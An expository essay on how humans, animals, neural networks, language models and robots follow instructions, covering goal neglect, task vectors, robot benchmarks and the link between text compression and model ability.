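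For the brain scans, Ito and colleagues used a measure called the parallelism score. Write $x$ for the list of activity levels in a brain region during a task. If the region represents the rules in a reusable way, then changing "either" to "both" should shift its activity in the same direction whether the other rule is "red" or "vertical":

$$x_{\text{both, red}}-x_{\text{either, red}}\approx x_{\text{both, vertical}}-x_{\text{either, vertical}}$$

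The score is the average cosine of the angle between such shifts. It is 1 if they all point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. When the score is high, the brain can get the pattern for an untried combination by adding a shift it has already learned.

The scores were highest where one would expect. Among the regions with a significant result, they averaged 0.29 for the finger rules, mainly in areas that control movement; 0.22 for the logical rules, mainly in frontal and parietal areas; and 0.15 for the sensory rules, mainly in areas for vision and attention. These averages are far below 1, so the brain's code for a rule seems to be partly reusable and partly specific to the combination of rules. That would fit the small loss of accuracy on new tasks, but brain scans are also noisy, and noise lowers the scores.

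Ito and colleagues also trained small artificial networks, because imaging alone can't show that parallel codes cause people to generalise. The networks received the rules as on-off codes rather than sentences. An untrained network scored 23% on the full tasks, about chance. After learning the rules one at a time, it scored 32% before any training on the full tasks. When the researchers trained networks on both single rules and pairs, the parallelism score and accuracy on unseen tasks rose together. This supports their explanation, though two quantities that both grow during training would be correlated anyway. Riveland and Pouget's network, which received sentences, is closer to a person hearing an instruction.

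### Knowing a rule without following it

*Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* contrasts slow learning by trial and error with instructed learning, which it describes as tending to be "fast, proactive, and error-free". "Error-free" is an overstatement, because people sometimes ignore part of an instruction even though they can repeat it correctly, a failure that psychologists call goal neglect.

In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues measured how common it is. They chose 88 people aged 19 to 65 whose scores on an intelligence test varied about as widely as in the general population. Each person did two tasks with five rules each, responding to pictures of animals in one and to coloured shapes in the other. Participants saw a description and an example of each rule on its own screen for 30 seconds. The researchers then questioned and corrected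 them until they could say what to do in every case. Participants did 16 practice trials, then 40 real ones with a new display every 2.3 seconds.

Average accuracy was only 56%. A rule counted as neglected if a person got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, which happened for 28% of the rules. In 65% of those cases, the person could still state the rule correctly afterwards. Performance correlated with the intelligence score at 0.57, compared with 0.38 for tests of remembering digits and 0.36 for tests of remembering the colours of dots. Leaving out the rules that people had misremembered didn't change the 0.57 correlation, so forgetting doesn't explain it.

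These results differ greatly from the 92% in the earlier experiment, but the participants in that experiment were young adults recruited around a university who had practised every rule for two hours. How well people follow new instructions depends a good deal on who they are and how much they have practised, so a fair comparison between people and machines should take both into account.

Neglect also depends on how much the instructions contain. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment in which participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. They had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the shapes matched in only colour or only form, and do nothing if they matched in both or neither. One group also learned to add up the digits if they appeared without shapes. The researchers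 then told this group that no such digits would appear, and both groups did the same trials. The group with the extra instruction was much more likely to neglect a rule, typically by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form.

That seemed to show that neglect depended on the total number of rules. Bhandari and Duncan corrected this by giving people tasks made of two separate parts and adding rules to one part at a time. Extra rules increased neglect of other rules in the same part but not in the other part. They also found that neglect developed over the first few trials, as people began to use the instructions. The 2008 result doesn't quite fit, because adding digits looks like a separate part, but perhaps people didn't separate the parts clearly when both used digits. Dividing a long set of instructions into distinct parts may help the reader more than just shortening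 it.

Language models also made more mistakes as instructions accumulated over a conversation, but they had more requirements to satisfy. The people in the 2008 experiment did worse because of an instruction they knew they wouldn't need.

People can also make the opposite mistake. According to *The task novelty paradox*, a stimulus can trigger a newly instructed plan like a "prepared reflex", even in a context where the plan doesn't apply.

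### Animals with and without words

Once monkeys know what kind of task to expect, they can learn new versions of it quite fast. In one experiment that Cole and colleagues describe, macaques had to learn which way to move their eyes when they saw a particular picture. They picked up new pairings in about five trials but needed 20 to reach 90% accuracy, which people in comparable experiments reached on the first trial. The monkeys had also spent months learning the format, which people learned in seconds or minutes. They learned new pairings quickly only when the pictures were new, so that no earlier associations interfered.

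It isn't clear that monkeys lack reusable parts. In 2011, Cole, Etzel and colleagues cited recordings in which neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex seemed to code each combination of rules separately. But the review *Cognitive Control* describes a more recent study in which macaques learned three tasks with shared components, such as judging a colour. The researchers found that the tasks also shared patterns of neural activity, most clearly in the lateral prefrontal cortex. If this is right, a good part of the monkeys' disadvantage is that nobody can tell them which parts to combine.

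*Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* reports that male rats and people both worked out a rule by testing one hypothesis after another, rather than by learning the correct action for every combination of cues. This explains why performance sometimes improves suddenly. Testing hypotheses is faster than searching blindly, but the animal still has to make mistakes that an instruction could have prevented.

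The bonobo Kanzi could follow instructions in spoken English. In a 1993 study, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him instructions such as "Put your ball on the pine needles" and "Knife the sweet potatoes". Cole and colleagues put his success rate on the first attempt at 74% in one place and 70% in another, and compare it to that of a child of about two and a half. Kanzi understood dozens of English words, so the researchers could ask for a new combination without first rewarding him for carrying it out, which they couldn't have done with a macaque.

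These two requests are weak evidence of whether Kanzi understood grammar. Someone who recognised only "knife" and "sweet potatoes" would probably do the right thing, because there isn't much else to do with them. Likewise, it is much easier to put a ball on pine needles than the other way round. A proper test needs pairs such as "put the ball on the hat" and "put the hat on the ball", where both actions are possible and only word order distinguishes them. The speaker also has to be out of sight, since a glance towards the ball could reveal the answer. Knowing the words and the situation is enough for many household requests, but a robot asked to put the red box on the blue one also needs to understand word order.

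The front part of the lateral prefrontal cortex is larger in bonobos than in any other non-human primate, and Cole and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Kanzi could do what macaques can't. But one exceptional animal is weak evidence for a difference between species, and Kanzi, unlike laboratory macaques, also knew English words.

Kanzi could act on the requests, and the household robot on "rinse cup kitchen", because both had already learned the words people used. If an animal hasn't learned the words, the trainer has to use rewards instead.

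An agent that lacks our concepts can sometimes follow our instructions through a translator. *ZapGPT* (Le, Erickson and colleagues, 2025) used free-form text to steer 50 simulated cells, which were circles that repelled one another in a square box. An existing language model turned a sentence into numbers, and a second network turned those numbers into a grid of forces on the cells. The researchers evolved the second network over 50 generations, keeping the versions that another AI model rated best at obeying "form a cluster". Of eight new prompts, the four that asked for a cluster brought the cells closer together, and three of the four that asked them to scatter moved them apart.

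The prompt "Drift apart from one another" did not significantly increase the distance between the cells, yet the model that graded the results for this prompt gave them an average score of 0.927 out of 1. The cells never received the prompt in any form and responded only to the forces and to their neighbours. The artificial translator interpreted the language, so the experiment doesn't show that real cells could follow instructions.

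## How a sentence sets the behaviour of a neural network

Like the ZapGPT researchers, Riveland and Pouget had a second network act on a language model's representation of a sentence. But their network had to perceive stimuli, remember them and respond, and they tested it on tasks it had never practised. They could also record the activity of every unit in the network, whereas nobody can record every neuron in a person who has just heard a rule.

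### From a sentence to a response

The acting part is a recurrent network, so its activity depends on its own earlier activity as well as on its inputs. This lets it retain information about a stimulus that has disappeared. It has 256 units and receives stimuli through two rings of 32 input units, one for each simulated sense. Each input unit responds most to one direction, so a stimulus at 90 degrees produces a hill of activity around the 90-degree unit, and a stronger stimulus produces a higher hill. The network responds with a hill of activity on a similar output ring. It must withhold its response while a separate input is on.

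The instruction takes another route. A pretrained language model processes the sentence, and the researchers average its final-layer activity over all the tokens. A layer of adjustable weights then reduces this average to 64 numbers, called $I$ here, which stay the same throughout a trial while the sensory input $X_t$ changes:

$$h_t=f(X_t,\,I,\,h_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=\sigma(W h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activity of the 256 units at time $t$, $y_t$ is the response, $W$ is a set of output weights, and $\sigma$ maps each output into the range from 0 to 1. This is an instruction-conditioned policy, with $X_t$ as the observation and $I$ as the instruction. In the main experiments the researchers froze the language model, so training on the tasks could change only how the rest of the system used the language model's output.

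The 50 tasks fall into five families. In the simplest, the network points towards a stimulus or directly away from it. In others, it must choose the stronger or weaker of two stimuli, or respond to the first of two only if it was stronger, or only if it lasted longer. In the last family, the network judges whether two stimuli match. Many tasks also have versions in which only one of the two senses counts. Each task had 20 differently worded instructions, and the researchers used 15 of them in training.

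The network learned from the correct output for each moment of a trial, rather than from a reward at the end. A trial counted as correct only if the network waited for the signal and then pointed within 18 degrees of the target, or gave no response when none was due. After training on all 50 tasks, the best version got 97% right with the five wordings it hadn't seen in training. So it could follow reworded instructions for tasks it had already been trained on.

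### Tasks the network had not practised

For the zero-shot test, the researchers trained networks on 45 tasks and scored the networks' first attempts at the other five. They compared several ways of specifying the task to the network.

| What identified the task | Correct on unpractised tasks |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary label | 39% |
| GPT-2 (about 100 million weights) | 57% |
| Word counts alone | 64% |
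| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 68% |
| CLIP's text model (about 60 million) | 68% |
| SBERT (about 100 million) | 79% |
| A larger SBERT (about 300 million) | 83% |
| Hand-coded task structure | 88% |

The 39% is well above what an untrained network would get, because the network had learned habits that help on all the tasks, such as waiting for the signal. At the other end, the hand-coded version built each task's label out of ten components, such as "weakest rather than strongest", which specified exactly how a new task related to the old ones. The best sentences came within five points of that version's score. Training the last layers of the larger SBERT on the tasks as well raised the score to 86%.

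The word-count result makes the 83% look a little less impressive. That version received only which words from a vocabulary of 181 appeared in the instruction, not their order, and it still made more than half of the improvement from 39% to 83%. In a set of tasks like this one, whether a sentence contains "stronger" or "weaker" reveals a lot about the task.

GPT-2 did worse than the word counts, which counts against the idea that learning to predict the next word supplies whatever an instruction needs. Riveland and Pouget attribute the difference to what each model had learned from. SBERT had extra training on pairs of sentences that people had labelled as implying each other, contradicting each other or being unrelated, whereas GPT-2 had only been trained to predict the next word. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since CLIP's text model matched GPT-2 XL with 4% as many weights.

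But this evidence comes from two old models used in an unusual way. Averaging over tokens may be a poor way to extract a sentence's meaning from a model whose activity at each token serves to predict the next one. Using the activity at the final token instead worked even worse. These models also had no instruction tuning. Some kind of pretraining clearly helped, because networks that had to learn language from the 50 tasks alone did poorly.

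The networks did worse in two harder tests. When the researchers held back four to six tasks from the same family at once, the larger SBERT version fell from 83% to 71%. The hand-coded version fell further, from 88% to 72%, so the sentences probably weren't the main problem. All versions did worse on the 30 tasks whose instructions contain a condition ("if the first is stronger, respond to it, otherwise don't"). The versions that used sentences dropped more than the hand-coded one on these tasks, so the more complicated grammar must explain part of the difficulty.

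### Why it works

Suppose a network has never practised the task "attend to the first sense and choose the weaker stimulus", but has practised choosing the stronger stimulus with either sense and the weaker one with the second sense. It could produce the activity needed for the new task by starting from its activity for "stronger, first sense" and adding the shift from "stronger" to "weaker" that it learned with the second sense. This requires the parallel codes that Ito and colleagues looked for in brain scans. In the larger SBERT version, the numbers for the instructions already had this arrangement, including those for the unpractised task, and the acting network's activity followed it. The network got 82% right on that task, against 92% with hand-coded structure and 22% with an arbitrary label.

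The GPT-2 XL version had no clear direction for "weaker rather than stronger" and scored 6%. That is well below the version with a meaningless label, so the network was probably choosing the stronger stimulus, as it had during practice. The activity of individual units supports this reading. In the SBERT version, a unit whose activity built up with the evidence for one stimulus reversed its response when the instruction asked for the weaker one, even on the unpractised task. In the GPT-2 XL version, some units failed to reverse.

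Riveland and Pouget measured this kind of structure more generally by training a simple classifier on one pair of tasks to distinguish, for example, "stronger" from "weaker", then testing it on another pair. The classifier's accuracy on unpractised tasks had a correlation of 0.61 with the network's zero-shot accuracy. In the SBERT versions, the structure emerged gradually within the frozen language model, but in the GPT-2 versions it mostly appeared only in the adjustable layer after the language model. That layer learned only from the practised tasks.

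To test whether the networks relied on the meaning of the sentences, which a correlation can't show, the researchers also gave a network the stimuli from one unpractised task with the instruction for another. Accuracy fell most in the versions that had done best, and the structure in the activity largely broke down. One would expect this if those versions had been using the sentences rather than guessing the task from the stimuli.

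None of the held-back tasks required a movement or a judgement that the network hadn't already practised in some other combination. The researchers also found that networks could learn new tasks by adjusting only the input weights and leaving the connections among the 256 units unchanged. The instruction therefore selects and recombines skills the network has already practised, much as Cole and colleagues propose for the prefrontal cortex, but it can't add a new skill.

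### From behaviour back to words

People can also describe a task they have worked out for themselves, and Riveland and Pouget built networks that do a version of this. They withheld the instruction from a trained network, froze all its weights, and gave it feedback on its responses. The feedback changed only the 64 numbers that normally come from the instruction, until the network did the task well. Another recurrent network, which had learned to reconstruct instructions from the first network's activity, then wrote a sentence. The researchers gave that sentence to a partner network of the same design and scored the partner's performance.

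| What the describing side had practised | Partner trained on all tasks | Partner new to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93% | 78% |
| Writing about the task but not doing it | 82% | 73% |
| Neither | 71% | 63% |

For the second row, the researchers also tried copying the 64 numbers straight into the partner, without any sentence. Partners trained on all tasks scored 30% this way, against 82% with the sentence. Those partners had already practised the task, so the 82% shows that the sentence identified the task for them. The figures for teaching a partner a new task are 73% with a sentence and 37% with copied numbers. The sentences weren't simply memorised, since 77% of those in this row were absent from the training set and partners did almost as well with the new ones.

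Copying failed because two networks with the same design and skills still end up with different weights, so numbers tuned for one are of little use in the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to copying, though, because both networks had the same frozen language model to give them a common code, while nobody trained anything to translate between the networks themselves. The result supports the view that separate agents need a shared medium, which in this case was language.

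Large language models can also infer an instruction from examples. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich and colleagues (2022) showed models a few pairs of inputs and outputs and asked for the instruction that connects them. This method has since become an ordinary research tool. For example, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) needed many instructions for some 50 simple tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, so they showed examples to a large model and asked it to write instructions for the task it inferred.

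### An instruction inside a language model

A language model receives the instruction and the input as one string of tokens, such as "Map a country to its capital city" followed by "Egypt", and processes both with the same weights. Researchers therefore have to find out where, if anywhere, the model represents the task.

One approach looks at attention heads, which are components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues took a model's internal state at one layer from a prompt with examples, inserted it into a prompt without them, and called what they had moved a task vector. Todd and colleagues followed in 2024 with function vectors, which come from a few attention heads. The method starts with prompts containing worked examples, such as Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago, and records each head's average output just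 before the model answers. Next come prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer reveal the task. The researchers replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. They pick the set $A$ of heads that help most across tasks, and for a task $k$ they add up the averages:

$$v_k=\sum_{j\in A}\bar a_{j,k}$$

where $\bar a_{j,k}$ is the average output of head $j$ on task $k$. If they then add $v_k$ to the model's activity about a third of the way through its layers, the model tends to do task $k$ even when nothing in the prompt mentions it.

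Davidson and colleagues extended this method from examples to instructions. Instead of shuffled answers, they used text unrelated to the task, such as encyclopedia passages or instructions for other tasks. When the best models were given only a word such as "Egypt", with no instruction, adding the resulting vector raised their accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

They then asked whether a model represents a task in the same way when it reads an instruction as when it sees examples. Judging by which heads were most useful, it mostly doesn't. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in the models with 3 billion weights, and four in those with 8 billion. Four is a small overlap but far more than chance would produce, since the larger models have 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 on average. The effect of examples was also concentrated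 in a few influential heads, while the effect of instructions was more spread out.

This may help explain why prompts with both an instruction and examples often work better than prompts with only one of them. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention.

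The vectors also hint at what instruction tuning does. In one model family whose training stages are all public, instruction vectors from the base model were weak, and they improved after training on good responses and again after training on human preferences. Yet when Davidson and colleagues added vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models, three of the base models did nearly as well as the tuned ones. Apparently, those base models could already do the tasks and mainly lacked a good way to identify the task from the sentence. In the smaller Llama models, the transfer had little effect or slightly hurt performance.

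These findings concern tasks with very short answers and models of at most 8 billion weights. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the models could also contain a shared representation that function vectors don't capture. It is unknown whether a long instruction to a coding agent produces a representation as simple as a single vector.

### Robots that take instructions

Some robots divide work between parts that communicate in words, as in Riveland and Pouget's simulation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced two models that work this way: Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 makes the plan, then gives Gemini Robotics 1.5 an instruction in ordinary language for each step. The company also has SIMA 2, an agent for virtual worlds that succeeds the instructable game-playing agent it presented in 2024. On its *Gemini Robotics* page, the company describes SIMA 2 as an agent that "plays, reasons, and learns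 with you".

Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and words and produces movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page describes it as working on robots ranging from tabletop machines to full humanoids. In a pilot with Mercedes-Benz, robots picked and packed parts with 96% success, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). A robot doing one kind of job could reach that rate even if its behaviour depended little on the wording of its instructions.

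Figures for the previous version, from July, cover more kinds of task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid called Apollo succeeded in picking things up 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. With a more dexterous pair of hands, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The wording of these two requests differs about as much as "choose the stronger" and "choose the weaker", but the movements are very different because a bulb has to meet its socket at the right angle before it can be screwed in, which doesn't matter when it is unscrewed.

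A general-purpose language model can also control a robot by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests this on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each of the ten tasks had a one-sentence goal, such as "Add the given number to the one on the abacus." The test isn't zero-shot, because a model first had five practice episodes per task, but it could keep only text from them, namely the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

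OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes on the abacus, the toy piano or a task of fitting a part onto a cart. The melodies and sums changed from scene to scene, so it couldn't have played the piano or used the abacus correctly just by repeating its actions from practice. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode.

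The same models could hardly do the housework tasks. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A model that can find checkmate in one move, another of the ten tasks, probably has basic knowledge about laundry.

Grounding, the link between words and the things or movements they refer to, can fail in two ways. The GPT-2 XL network apparently did the wrong task, although it had practised every movement it needed. The humanoid seems to have had the right task but no reliable way of doing it. A success rate alone can't distinguish these failures, but the pattern of failures across robots points to the second. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. According to the article, robot models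 generally do well at simple grasping and placing but much worse with complicated contact, tools and soft objects.

These limits are changing quickly. On those 16 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. On the hardest real-robot tasks in another benchmark, the best language model finishes about one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

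It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from knowledge of text. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, compared 21 language models and found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra is far better with robots than its coding scores predict. On Playground's scale, the excess multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine, and is almost as large after allowing for general ability. Playground suspects that developers have begun training their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm it. If that's right, the newest models get part of their skill from practice, as Riveland and Pouget's network did.

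## How predicting text compresses knowledge, and what that says about ability

A language model picks up what it knows about laundry, class diagrams or the capital of Japan by learning to predict text that mentions them. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication proves that the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text exactly. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that today's AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. This link between compression and ability is an empirical claim, and it holds better for base models than for finished agents.

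### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model, and the sender wants to transmit three tokens. The model gave the first token a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. A token with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so together they cost

$$-\log_2\tfrac{1}{2}-\log_2\tfrac{1}{4}-\log_2\tfrac{1}{8}=1+2+3=6\text{ bits}$$

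The bit counts add up because the probabilities multiply. The model gave the whole sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and it takes 6 bits to pick out one of 64 equally likely possibilities.

A method called arithmetic coding produces the six bits. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. Suppose the actual first token gets the lower half, from 0 to 1/2. The sender then divides that half using the model's probabilities for the second token, and the actual second token might get the top quarter, from 3/8 to 1/2. If the third token gets the bottom eighth of that piece, the final interval runs from 24/64 to 25/64. In binary, 24 is 011000, and those six digits identify this interval among the 64 intervals of equal width. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions,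 and at each step picks the token whose share contains that interval.

Real probabilities are rarely this neat, but rounding adds very little to the code's length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that, assuming exact arithmetic, keeps the code for an entire text less than two bits longer than the ideal. The six bits are useless to a receiver that doesn't have the model, much as "rinse cup kitchen" is useless to a robot that hasn't learned the words.

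For a text of $n$ tokens, the ideal compressed length is

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log_2 P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Pretraining adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the probabilities in this sum as large as possible, which makes $L$ as small as possible. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that pretraining therefore explicitly optimises a model's ability to encode text in few bits.

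Dividing $L$ by $n$ gives the average number of bits per token. Researchers usually take natural logarithms instead of base 2 and call the average the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, such as "chocolate" after "I really like", and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Dividing the loss by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts it to bits. The three tokens above average 2 bits each, or a log-perplexity of 1.39. The perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

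Even a perfect model couldn't bring the average down to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, such as the name a novelist gives to a minor character. The average is the sum of this unavoidable part, called the entropy of the text, and an excess caused by differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Only the excess can shrink as a model learns, and nobody knows how large the entropy of English or of computer code is.

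A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a certain letter to a file makes the compressed version 3 bits longer, we can treat the compressor as having predicted that letter with probability $2^{-3}$, or 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this to make gzip, an ordinary file compression program, fill in the missing right-hand side of pictures. Its results were much noisier than a language model's, though neither program produced coherent pictures. Gzip works by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and few people would say that it knows anything about pictures or English. The equivalence between prediction and compression holds for every predictor, even one this simple, so it doesn't show what a model has learned in order to predict well.

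### A text model that compresses pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues used arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to compress three one-gigabyte datasets. The models compressed the data in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
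|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 (the method in 7-Zip) | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG for images, FLAC for sound | – | 58.5% | 30.3% |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla than its table of results does: 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set, a model trained mainly on text beat formats designed for pictures and sound.

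Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, which makes the 8.3% there less impressive. The pictures and speech are a better test. Some websites may contain images or audio written out as text, but Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that this explains the result. Learning to predict Wikipedia isn't enough to compress pictures, since the small model more than doubled their size. Chinchilla seems to have adapted to each piece as it went along. Compression generally improved towards the end of a piece, although the weights stayed the same. After a few hundred brightness values, for instance, a model could infer that neighbouring values tend to be similar. No model could compress random data, which came out 0.8% larger with Chinchilla and more than twice as large with the small model.

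### Counting the model itself

The receiver needs a copy of Chinchilla to decode the compressed data. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so compressing one gigabyte and sending it with the model means sending about 14,000% of the original size. By the table's figures, Chinchilla saves 0.147 gigabytes per gigabyte of Wikipedia compared with LZMA2. At that rate, it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes before the total saving equaled the size of the weights.

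Counting the model's size matters because a program that contained the whole file could otherwise compress it to almost nothing without having found any pattern in it. The Large Text Compression Benchmark, which has run for more than 20 years, prevents this by adding the size of the decoder, including any weights, to the size of the compressed file. The task is to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. In September 2026, an entry described in *tufazip* (He, 2026) took second place with 105.39 megabytes, or 10.5% of the original. That is only a little worse than Chinchilla's 8.3%, which leaves out 140 gigabytes of weights.

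He managed this by training the model during compression. The program starts from a pretrained network that takes up only 4.33 megabytes. It predicts some text, encodes it, and trains on it before moving to the next part. The decoder recovers the same text and repeats the same training, so both sides end up with the same network of 163 million weights without transmitting it. At two bytes each, those weights would have taken 326 megabytes, three times the size of the whole entry.

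The same accounting works for pretraining. A model that goes through its corpus once predicts each token before training on it, so the sum of its losses plus the length of the training program is the size of a valid compressed copy of the corpus. Anyone with enough computers could decode that copy by repeating the training. Delétang and colleagues mention this form of coding and note that it suits very large networks better, but they didn't use it because it requires training the network both to encode and to decode. By this measure, a large model can compress its training text well despite its size, provided it learns fast enough for its losses to fall early.

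### What the weights keep

Downloading a model provides the weights but no accompanying encoded file. The weights alone can't reproduce the corpus exactly, so they are a lossy compression of it, like a photograph saved at low quality.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated how much information a language model can store. They trained GPT-style models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the amount of data grew, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83.

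At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits. If its training corpus has 10 trillion tokens, that is about 0.003 bits per token. Storing the corpus exactly would take a few hundred times as much, because even OpenAI's recent models need about one bit for each token of code they haven't seen.

Since pretraining lowers the average loss over the whole corpus, we would expect a model to use its limited space for whatever saves the most bits in total. A ten-digit phone number that appears once takes about 33 bits to store and saves about 33 bits in total. Storing which of about 200 capital cities is Japan's takes about 8 bits, but can save up to 8 bits each time the fact appears, which may be many thousands of times. Procedures can save even more for the space they use. A table of every sum of two three-digit numbers would take up millions of bits, while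 the method of adding column by column is short and also works for longer numbers.

In other experiments, too, models learned facts better when the facts appeared more often in training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024). The models could store about 2 bits of these facts per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern for real facts. A model with 176 billion weights answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten training documents were relevant to the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 were.

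In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated which of five million training documents had most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from question to question and often contained the answer. For simple mathematics problems, the same documents tended to influence answers to many problems of one type, and they showed a procedure for solving such problems but rarely contained the answer.

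When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With more text, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on patterns that carry over to new text. Models can still reproduce exact wording, as OpenAI found when leading models reproduced parts of SWE-bench Verified. An agent therefore brings uneven knowledge to a short instruction. If asked to fix pyreverse, it can probably rely on its weights for how Python classes work, but it would be unwise to rely on them for the name of an obscure pylint function when it could open the file.

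*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin et al., 2026) describes another kind of forgetting, which occurs in a model's internal activity as it processes text rather than in what its weights store. In theory, there is a best possible trade-off between discarding information about the text so far and predicting what follows. Conklin and colleagues found that pretraining brings models close to this optimum, and that how close a model gets helps predict its benchmark scores, even across model families.

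### Better compressors score higher on tests

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress text better also do better on benchmarks. They used 31 public models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. To measure compression, they collected about 100 million characters each of web pages, code and mathematics papers. All of this text dated from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They also gave every model the same length of context, because having more of the preceding text makes prediction easier.

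They measured bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each compress a 1,000-character passage to 400 bits, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The models compress the passage equally well, but the first uses 1.6 bits per token and the second uses 2.

Across the 19 general-purpose models, bits per character had a correlation of −0.93 with the average benchmark score. A straight line predicted that score with a typical error of about three percentage points. The other 12 models were specialists that the researchers tested only in their own field. Within the three fields, the correlations were about −0.94 to −0.95. The models came from many companies and had different training data and designs, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model family.

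It covers a narrow range, though. The general-purpose models all needed between about 0.4 and 0.54 bits per character, and Huang and colleagues left out poorly trained models because their scores were too noisy. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested models on a wider set of programming languages and coding tasks and found a logarithmic relationship. Each halving of the bits per character then adds the same amount to the score, so the same reduction in bits raises the score more for a model that already compresses well. The 2025 paper suggests that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve.

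Huang and colleagues also focused on base models, because a model is no longer a general compressor of arbitrary text after instruction tuning. But nearly all the models that people give instructions to have been instruction-tuned.

### OpenAI's record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

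These differences look small. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, a model gives the right token a probability of 37% on average (geometric mean). At 0.91 the average is 40%, and at 0.76 it is 47%. It seems odd that ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that does original mathematics.

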